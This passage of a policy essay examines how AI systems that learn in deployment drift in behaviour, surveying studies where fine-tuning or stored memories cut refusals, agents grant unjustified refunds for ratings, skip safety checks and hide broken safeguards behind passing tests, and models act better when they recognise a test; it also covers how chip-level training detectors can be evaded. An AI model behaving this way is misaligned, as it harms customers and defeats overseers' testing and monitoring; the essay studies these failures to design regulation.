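| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

None of the eight models gained more than 1.3 points in capability on average, so a limit of 2 points over the frozen reference would have passed them all. A count of refusals would also have missed the problem in Gemma-3-12B, which refused slightly more often while its behaviour got worse. Some of these changes would have been obvious to users, though. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by more than 26 points, and the researchers scored only the coherent ones. They also suspect that part of Ministral's shift is lost ability, and that Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because the adapter reached fewer of its components.

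### Disputed causes and incomplete cures

Researchers disagree about why such narrow training causes broader misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI's models before and after fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misbehaviour more strongly than any other. On this account, the training strengthens a nasty character that the model could already imitate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that the training erodes the model's earlier safety training. That can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also produced it in models without safety training.

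Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured the distance between each of 822 test questions and the training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model gave more malicious answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, so predictions for a single question would be weaker. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, with the content unchanged, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

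The disagreement affects which questions a regulator should ask. A general questionnaire could detect the change if training alters a model's whole character, but if the damage is concentrated near the training data, the regulator needs questions that resemble that data.

There is reason to test a retrained model with both standard questions and prompts that resemble the data that made it misbehave. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, but Dubiński and colleagues found that such training can leave models misbehaving in particular contexts. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, and it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked it to write its answers as a Python string, the form used in the insecure code, the rate was 22.3%. Models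 that had first learned insecure code still misbehaved in code-like contexts after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to doubt quick recoveries. A few good examples appeared to erase the misbehaviour almost at once, but much of that effect came from differences in response length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then well-behaved again. They consider the phenomenon more brittle than earlier work implied.

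### Training on harmless data

The retailer's staff would not knowingly mark harmful conversations as good, but they might do so by mistake, for example if the assistant tells a customer to bypass the safety switch on a dishwasher door and the customer thanks it. Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour in code-like contexts even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, so a few bad conversations in a week's batch could matter.

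Fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests within five training steps. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 100 harmless examples were enough to weaken them. Even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training, attacks succeeded more than 52% of the time.

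By contrast, Domingues and colleagues found almost no shift in adapters trained on well-behaved answers to the prompts in twelve of their datasets. The results may differ because the 100-example experiments changed all of a model's weights, while an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. But *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for finding and repairing such damage, reports that training adapters on harmless data has also eroded safety training. The retailer would have to test its own adapter to learn whether this had happened.

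A model that generates its own training data can also become less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined models that had improved by inventing programming problems and solving them. Every one was less safe afterwards, and two that were tracked over 200 training steps declined gradually, although the researchers noticed nothing explicitly harmful in the data. A separate agent that had learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it used to fail began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing sites.

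OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which is a harmless example of the same kind of spread. The company had rewarded these mentions only when the "Nerdy" personality was switched on, but during training they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The company says the habit developed without the falling test score or odd training statistic that usually points to a bug. The habit came from OpenAI's own training, not from learning from customers, but an operator that rewards a style in one setting could also cause a more harmful habit to spread to others.

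### What ordinary memories do

An agent can keep notes without any training, and research on such notes provides some of the most relevant evidence for the retailer. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down the strategies it learned. They then gave it requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context window.

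| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Neither | 0% | 25.0% |

The weights were the same in both cases, and the strategies came from legitimate work. The experiment doesn't show why the refusals fell. The advice may have encouraged the agent to finish every task, or a harmful request may look more normal when surrounded by pages about programming.

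In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history recorded past actions and the ratings they had earned, and ended with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the customer or the company. None of them did this without the histories. One medical agent, which had learned that reassurance pleased patients, recommended deep breathing to somebody who had been shot. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

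A longer simulation, closer to the retailer's situation, ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of requests and tested it with 10 questions after every tenth round. The agent behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it learned that refunds lead to high ratings. The retailer's staff could teach the assistant the same thing by marking conversations with happy customers as good.

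Two papers describe a related mistake, in which an agent applies a memory too broadly. A user might tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation when it renames holiday photos. If the agent records that the user dislikes being asked, it may later delete a folder of contracts without asking. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compares fresh sessions with and without memories of harmless interactions. In simulated high-stakes tasks, the memories led agents to take irreversible actions without asking, skip safety checks and hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. Sometimes the stored note was already too broad, and sometimes the agent read too much into an accurate transcript. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) is also about one-off requests becoming permanent, insecure defaults.

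An operator looking for such changes could easily misread its own records. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) warns against plotting an agent's violations over time and attributing any increase to its memory. If the agent handles email, for example, the messages it receives may have become riskier. The operator could separate the two causes by giving the same week's messages to the current version and to a copy with the approved memory.

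### Opinions that shift during a conversation

A model's stated views can also change. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after they discussed or read something. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions. When the models did their own research, they changed between 1.7% (GPT-5) and 10.8% (Grok 4) of their answers.

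The researchers also had models choose tools in tasks where each choice implied an opinion. Those choices shifted too, though not always by the same amount as the models' stated views. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40.0% of its choices after a debate, well above the change in its stated views.

The debates probably exaggerate the danger for routine use. Their safety questions were close calls, because two models had disagreed on them at the start. A model that answers partly at random will change some of its answers to such questions even without reading any new text. Also, a shift within one session counts as adaptation only if the system saves the conversation, or a conclusion drawn from it, and reads it again in the next session.

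### Too weak to do harm

Supporters of a capability restriction can reasonably reply that it is meant to keep systems too weak to do great harm, whatever their goals. If a system can't help anyone build a biological weapon even after testers have removed every refusal, no later change in its dispositions will enable it to. Removing the refusals is therefore the right way to test, because it assumes the worst about the system's dispositions in advance.

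Dispositions are also harder to measure than capabilities, because somebody has to decide whether a reply is deceptive, whereas a mathematics problem has a correct answer. The experiments above mostly leave that decision to another language model. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.6 between their judge's scores and a human's. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the original models already counted as deceptive between 46% and 70% of the time, which suggests that the test covers much more than most people would call lying. A regulator that blocked updates on such evidence would face many appeals.

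Freezing capability protects against changes in disposition if the approved system was harmless with its refusals removed. Many useful systems would fail that condition, and a regulator would approve them because they normally refuse harmful requests or because only certain people can use them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, already gets full marks on a security test. If its capability were frozen, it could still attack software, and how much damage it did would depend on its disposition to do so.

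Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the coding agent with the repair strategies would have carried out 6 without its memory and 206 with it. Without memory, it succeeded at everything it didn't refuse, so greater skill could not have raised the number. Its success rate was lower, about 45%, on the requests it no longer refused once it had memory, but the total still rose 34-fold because it refused fewer requests. A capability limit would have had no effect on this increase.

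Almost any useful system can already cause less dramatic harms. The retailer's assistant can issue refunds and read customers' records, and it needs no new skill to refund everyone who complains or to tell a worried customer that a leaking machine is safe. The MIRI draft could reasonably leave such problems to other laws, since its purpose is to prevent catastrophe. But a capability limit alone protects people from catastrophe only if it is set in the right place, and nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be to become dangerous. If the limit is too high, a well-behaved system just below it is much better than a deceitful one.

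### A disposition delta

The obvious remedy is a second gate next to the capability test. The regulator lists unwanted behaviours and compares how often the adapted system and the frozen reference show each of them:

D(b) = r(adapted, b) − r(reference, b)

Here r is the rate of behaviour b on the same prompts. As with capability, an update passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval lies below a margin. A reasonable list for the assistant would have three entries:

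- *Refusal.* Does it comply with requests for malicious code or another customer's address?
- *Honesty.* Does it agree with a customer who is plainly wrong, or hide a mistake of its own?
- *Authorised scope.* If the quickest solution needs a record it isn't allowed to open, does it try to open it?

The last is the easiest to score, because the database log shows whether the assistant tried and no judge has to interpret its words.

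The list should be short and specific because many changes in disposition are welcome. For example, the assistant used to hand every warranty dispute to the staff, and the retailer is glad it now settles some of them. A rule against any change in behaviour would forbid most of what the assistant is supposed to learn.

In this comparison, testers should let each version keep its own notes, instructions and scaffold, and leave its refusals in place, to find out what customers will encounter. A capability test instead gives the reference the helpful notes and the new scaffold. If testers had also given the reference the coding agent's strategies, the comparison would not have shown the 45-point loss in refusals.

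Domingues and colleagues divide each change in a behaviour's rate by how much worse the rate could have become, which makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare in research. But a rise in harmful compliance from 0.6% to 20.6% and a rise from 60% to 68% both score about 0.2. A regulator should care much more about the first, so the plain difference between the rates is a better basis for a rule, perhaps with a stricter margin where the reference almost never misbehaves.

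A separate margin for each behaviour is better than one overall score. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misalignment on the eight questions that Betley's team used. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

The number of prompts needed is manageable. If the assistant and its reference give different results on 2% of harmful requests, about 390 prompts are enough to show that a harmless update has stayed within a 2-point margin. That is a fifth of the number needed for a typical capability. With a margin of 0.2 points and differences on 0.2% of prompts, the test needs about 3,900. Writing realistic prompts and checking the judge would take more effort than running the prompts.

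### What the second gate would have caught

Applied to the studies above, a disposition delta would have caught the largest changes and missed some of the stranger ones.

| Change | What a test would have measured | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent remembers its repair strategies | Refusals fall from 99.4% to 54.4% | Yes |
| A service agent learns that refunds earn high ratings | Unjustified refunds rise suddenly | Yes, if the test includes refunds and comes after the change |
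| GPT-4o learns from 20% insecure code, standard questions | Misaligned answers stay below 0.4% | No |
| The same model, answers written as code | 22.3% of answers are misaligned | Yes |
| A rewarded personality spreads goblins | Nothing, unless somebody counts goblins | No |

The two rows on GPT-4o show why some test prompts should resemble the system's recent training data. For the retailer, that means putting the honesty questions in the middle of an ordinary complaint. As with capability, tests can miss behaviours that aren't on the list. A second gate would have stopped OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update only if flattery had been listed. A system might also behave better when it recognises a test.

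A comparison also can't detect a fault that both versions share. Shao and colleagues gave agents 371 pieces of software, all containing hidden malicious code, from which to build new tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of them. In another experiment, agents wrote their own tools and then used them unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. A frozen reference would probably do equally badly on both, so the regulator would again need to set an absolute limit or require the operator to check new tools before the system uses them.

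Shao and colleagues also tested an agent whose software automatically reorganised its steps to get better results on programming tasks. The new arrangement produced three answers and picked the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal or a harmless imitation. An operator that considered this a routine software improvement would have had no reason to test for a drop in refusals, so scaffold changes should also have to pass the second gate.

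### Making a character that lasts

Developers might prevent some of these failures by giving a model a character that survives later learning. They have little existing work to build on, because many alignment methods assume a single, unchanging base model, as the 2025 keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out.

The simplest repairs help only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A round of safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original level. The retailer could add such a round to its Sunday job, but it would have to check every week whether the training had worked.

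In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds a sentence to the training examples saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, for instance that cheating is allowed in this exercise, so that the model doesn't learn to cheat in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this removed the misbehaviour on standard questions, but that sentences resembling the added one could bring it back, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own answers than from somebody else's. The retailer's risk may therefore be somewhat lower, because its adapter learns from the assistant's own conversations.

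Developers could also try to protect the part of the network responsible for safe behaviour while the rest learns, though this may interfere with the learning. *SafeTune* cites evidence that updates for safety and for capability don't separate neatly.

Some safety researchers want stronger *character training*, which would teach a model its values so thoroughly that even direct fine-tuning could hardly override them. To test stability, they suggest giving the model a short list of principles to reflect on and revise, then passing the revised list to a fresh copy, and repeating this until a copy leaves the list unchanged. If the final list is close to the first, the character is probably fairly stable under reflection. It is uncertain whether deployed systems will reconsider their goals in this way. They may reflect only on how to do a task, and a model that starts with good values may have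 little reason to abandon them. The experiments above changed habits and opinions, but none showed a system deliberately revising its goals.

The same researchers would prefer systems to store what they learn as readable text, which people can edit or delete, and to keep the weights fixed. A stricter version lets the learning system write only brief advice, while the frozen model answers the customer. For the retailer, the January model would answer every complaint using a page of advice accumulated by the assistant, which staff could read before it took effect. They would catch a note that said "always refund", but they might well approve strategies like the coding agent's, which came from ordinary repairs and still reduced its refusals by nearly half.

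## Whether an outside inspector could check compliance

If the retailer ran every test itself and passed, the regulator would still have only the retailer's word for it. An operator that could lose its approval over a high score has a motive to submit a favourable copy for testing or leave a training run out of the log. A test can support a legal restriction only if somebody else can apply it, or at least check the results. That takes different access for each test:

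| Test | What the inspector needs | Hardest thing to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain over a frozen reference | Working copies of the approved and current systems, with their notes, tools and scaffolds, and enough access to tune prompts or fine-tune | That the tested copy is the one customers use |
| Declared task domain | The approved task list, permission settings, tool and database logs, a sample of conversations | That the listed connections are the only ones |
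| Generality of gains | The same access as for a measured gain, plus the training data and a secret pool of tasks | Which tasks the system has never trained on |
| Update caps | Update logs, training data, chip records, the weights before and after each update | That no training took place off the record |
| Reversibility | Checkpoints (saved states of the weights) with dated hashes, old notes, a spare machine for the drill | That no other copy survives |

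A declared domain is the easiest to inspect. Permissions are settings in ordinary software, so an inspector can read them in an afternoon and then try a forbidden query. Caps and reversibility are harder to inspect because she has to rule out unlogged training runs. She can confirm a logged run by repeating it, but she can't confirm from the log that there were no others.

### Matching the tested system to the one in use

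Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that one of the main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's AI is making sure they test the correct model. One remedy is a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from them. If the same code and weights run inside it during evaluation and deployment, the inspector has tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

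A system that learns matches the version that was tested only until its next update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is "loss of certification" rather than computing time, because test reports and sign-offs refer to one exact set of weights. It proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing the released file. Of the eight steps in its argument, one is proved, six rest on measurements, and one remains open.

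If the method works, it is convenient for operators but makes a ban on capability growth harder to enforce. An inspector who compared only the released file with the approved one would find that they matched, even though the model had learned something. She would also have to examine whatever the running system had added on top of that file. For the retailer's assistant, that means taking a snapshot of the adapter, the notes and the permissions at a time she chooses, since the notes can change several times in a morning.

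### Repeating the Sunday job

An inspector can check an update log by repeating some of the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the operator divides the training into blocks and records the state at the start and end of each. The inspector then repeats a block inside a trusted execution environment. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the recorded data, and matching results show that the operator ran the computation in the log. The results need to agree only within a small tolerance, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Each block can be verified separately, so the inspector can check a few chosen at random.

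The retailer's whole training job takes about 90 minutes on eight chips, so an inspector could repeat one full week's training every quarter. She would need the marked conversations in their original order, and also the previous week's adapter if training had continued from it. Repeating the training would confirm what went into the adapter, but she would still have to test the adapter itself.

A cryptographic proof could in principle serve the same purpose without revealing the weights or the conversations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the overhead of such proofs for running a model and for low-rank fine-tuning, the kind of training that produces an adapter. It lists seven open problems that hinder practical use and finds that memory capacity limits which jobs an operator can prove.

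### Training and serving on the same chips

Chip records are the obvious place to look for training that is missing from the log. Under the MIRI draft, monitors first determine whether chips are running existing AIs (inference) or training new ones. Scher and colleagues think detecting the creation of a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous.

A system that learns while it serves customers does both on the same chips. Evidence of training therefore doesn't show a violation by itself, and the inspector has to find out how much training took place and on what data. This is manageable in the retailer's case because training happens at a fixed time on Sunday night. It would be harder with a system that changed its weights after every conversation.

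Recent experiments show that monitors can often recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. On the hardest unfamiliar workloads, including disguised ones, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The classifier also mislabelled about 3% of other work as training, which would mean roughly 300 false alarms in one check of 10,000 chips that were not training. Rahman and Tajdari treat mixing training with inference as a form of evasion, so an inspector could mistake a system permitted to learn this way for one evading detection.

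Electrical measurements can be more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that a single weight update can remain visible in a chip's electrical signal even when inference runs before and after it. An inspector might therefore be able to count updates and compare the total with the operator's log, which would be useful when a system is allowed only a set number of updates.

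Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and trained a detector only on the declared work, in this case inference and idling, so that it would flag anything else. On one chip running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, after a median of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

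The weak point is the recording the detector learns from. Kimpson found that if the recording contains training, the detector can later miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. In the experiment this represented sabotage by the operator, but it would be normal for a system that is allowed to learn, because permitted training is declared work and belongs in the recording. A detector that accepts the Sunday job might also accept a different job that draws current in the same way. Kimpson didn't test this case, but did find that the detector reacted equally to ordinary training and to training that discarded every update, so the current shows what the chip is doing but not whether the model has changed.

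A regulator could restore the distinction by requiring operators to do all weight updates on a separate, declared set of chips. The MIRI draft would already let inspectors slow the connections between chips, since large-scale training needs much faster connections than inference does. But operators could still train an adapter that fits on one machine. The retailer's eight H100s would also be exempt from monitoring if it kept them on its own premises, because the draft covers only clusters larger than sixteen H100s.

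A chip monitor of this kind would not detect the assistant's notes, because the assistant writes them by ordinary inference. To check the notes, an inspector would have to regenerate some of the assistant's answers. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), an operator claims that a computation turned a given input into a given output, and an outsider later chooses which claims to rerun. Exact repetition matters because a dishonest operator could otherwise blame a mismatch on rounding. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adds a device that fingerprints all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator has to keep the original data for as long as it may need to prove compliance.

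Both proposals are harder to apply when f itself changes. After the assistant writes a note at eleven o'clock, nobody can reproduce its ten o'clock answers without a copy of the notes as they stood then. The retailer could store every version cheaply, but a developer with a separate system for each customer would have to store far more.

Much of this technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips need 18 months to four years of development, and then four more years to become common enough. *Beyond Training* examines twenty ways of governing inference and names verification as the main constraint in every scenario it considers. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because inspectors with physical access can often do without the missing technology. They were writing about hostile governments, but a domestic regulator can send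 an inspector to the retailer's office, and the retailer is much less able than a government to deceive her.

### A million copies

Everything so far assumes one shared assistant. Suppose instead that a developer sells a personal assistant to a million people, and each copy learns from its owner and updates its weights every week. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour because users tamper with it or because it accidentally loses its safety training. This could happen to some of the million copies and not others.

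Testing every copy would be too expensive. At 1,950 questions per copy, testing for one capability would require 1.95 billion answers a week. If each answer cost one cent, that would come to about €1 billion a year, and a regulator testing for twenty capabilities would need about €20 billion a year.

Inspecting a random sample of copies takes much less work than inspecting all of them. The table shows how many copies an inspector must sample for a 95% chance of including at least one that has exceeded the limit.

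| Copies over the limit, out of a million | Copies to draw |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

An inspector could afford to sample 300 copies a week. She should ask each copy more than 1,950 questions, because with only 1,950, a fifth of harmless copies would fail by chance, or 60 a week. With 5,700 questions each, an average of fewer than one harmless copy a week would fail. The weekly sample would then need 1.7 million answers, which cost about €17,000. The inspector couldn't work out the best prompts for each copy by hand, so she would have to use the same automatic procedure for all of them.

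The developer should give the inspector a hash of every copy before she draws the sample, so that it can't change a copy undetected after learning she has chosen it. A million hashes of 32 bytes take up 32 megabytes. Storing the copies themselves takes far more space. At 100 megabytes each, weekly versions of a million copies fill 5.2 petabytes in a year.

An audit of this size works well for detecting drift that affects many users. If 10,000 copies had exceeded the limit, the inspector would probably know within a week. If 100 had exceeded it and stayed above it, she would have a 79% chance of finding at least one within a year. For a single copy, the chance is about 1.5%. That chance may be acceptable for a product that gives bad financial advice, but it offers little reassurance to someone who thinks one escaped system could be catastrophic.

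### Simulated histories and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two methods to replace testing after every update. Evaluators would run simulated histories in a *trajectory sandbox* before release, and a *predictive monitor* would forecast how each copy will change after release.

The sandbox is meant for studying the whole population. It should show how often ordinary use goes wrong, how easily an attacker could corrupt a well-behaved copy, and whether a system's abilities can keep growing or will level off.

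Suppose evaluators simulate a year of use for 10,000 copies of the personal assistant, and 12 exceed the limit. They should expect about 1,200 in a million to exceed it, with a 95% interval from roughly 620 to 2,100. If none exceeded it in the simulation, the true number could still be as high as 300 in a million. These figures assume that the simulated users behave like real ones, which is probably a larger source of error than the sample size.

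The monitor might, for instance, estimate the probability that a copy's skill at finding software flaws will cross a threshold. An inspector can check such forecasts without understanding how the monitor works, by seeing whether about one in ten of the copies given a 10% probability cross the threshold.

Forecasts would also improve the audit. Suppose ten copies have exceeded the limit. A random draw of 300 copies has a 0.3% chance of including any of them. If all ten are among the 10,000 copies ranked as highest risk, a random draw of 300 from that group has a 26% chance. The inspector should still take part of her sample at random from all copies, in case the forecasts are wrong.

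Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the sandbox to matter more for harmless use that goes wrong, and the monitor to matter more for deliberate manipulation, where the sequence of inputs may reveal the attacker. They also want reporting channels like those for drug side effects. So far this is mostly a research programme, and forecasting a single conversation is very different from forecasting a year of weight updates.

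### Reading other people's notes

To make a forecast for one copy, an inspector needs its current state, including its notes, and a personal assistant's notes may cover its owner's illnesses, debts and quarrels. With a weekly sample of 300, an inspector would examine up to 15,600 people's assistants a year, nearly all of them harmless.

One solution is to test each copy inside a trusted execution environment and release only the scores. The grading has to happen there too, because a copy's answer to a question about planning may include private details, such as its owner's divorce. The inspector then can't read the answers to find out why a copy failed, or whether the automatic grader made a mistake. A developer could let the inspector see the answers from failed copies only, preferably with the owner's consent.

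The MIRI draft faces a similar problem with sensitive training data. It gives inspectors supervised access, requires a record of what they look at, and forbids them to take data away. These rules protect trade secrets fairly well but personal privacy less so, because an official still reads the person's private notes. Asking for volunteers would avoid the intrusion, but people who had taught their assistants something illegal would be unlikely to come forward.

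A developer could also keep personal facts in a separate store and let the weights learn only from material that many users share. An inspector could then test one set of weights instead of a million, and run most capability tests without opening the personal stores. This is a strong argument for shared updates, although a bad one would reach every user at once. Testing only the weights could also miss capabilities the system gains from worked examples in personal notes.

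### Systems that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a bigger problem for measuring dispositions than for measuring most capabilities. A model that recognises a test of honesty can act honestly until the test ends, but recognising a mathematics exam doesn't solve the problems. Capability tests are still vulnerable, because a model that recognises one may score below its true ability.

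The comparison with a frozen reference doesn't cancel the effect if the two versions differ in how often they recognise a test. Suppose both would mislead 10% of real customers, but neither misleads anyone when it knows that it is being tested. The reference recognises 20% of the test prompts and the updated version recognises 60%:

| | Frozen reference | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads real customers | 10% | 10% |
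| Recognises a test prompt | 20% | 60% |
| Misleads the tester | 8% | 4% |

The disposition delta is −4 points, which looks like an improvement, but customers are no better off. If the updated version had been worse, misleading 20% of real customers, the test would show 8% for both versions and the update would pass.

Learning in use could widen this difference, because a system that keeps notes may keep notes about its tests. The inspector should work on a spare copy and delete it afterwards, so that the assistant in service never stores the questions. She can also mix her prompts with real complaints, with the names removed, so that the test resembles ordinary work. The best evidence comes from actual use, such as the retailer's database log, which also covers the times when no test was under way.

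Simulated histories have the same weakness. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system that chooses its own tasks might explore differently once it detects that it is in a sandbox. A monitor trained on those histories would then learn to predict how the system behaves under observation.

### What auditors could ask to see

An inspector needs a legal right to all this material, and current proposals offer little access to updates after release. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, federal evaluators could request figures through testing agreements between government and industry, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. Evaluators might learn from these figures how much of the next model an AI system had built, but the office's announcement mentions no right to see the update log of a product already on sale.

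The MIRI draft would allow much more inspection of training runs above its reporting threshold. The treaty's technical body could request checkpoints, including the finished model, as well as the code and data. The Sunday job is far below the threshold, so the body would not see it.

The draft also suggests embedding American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Someone who works in the building every day is well placed to hear about a training run that no log or checkpoint would reveal. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protection to be effective. But the draft gives the embedded auditors the task of checking research, so a regulator that wanted them to follow updates to released products would have to say so.

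A law covering the retailer's assistant would also have to bind both the retailer and the developer. The retailer holds the notes, conversations and database log, and could give them all to an inspector in a day. The developer holds the main model's weights and may be the only company able to run the January version or fine-tune it for a thorough test. If the law binds only the retailer, the inspector can examine all the retailer's records but may still be unable to measure the assistant's full capability.
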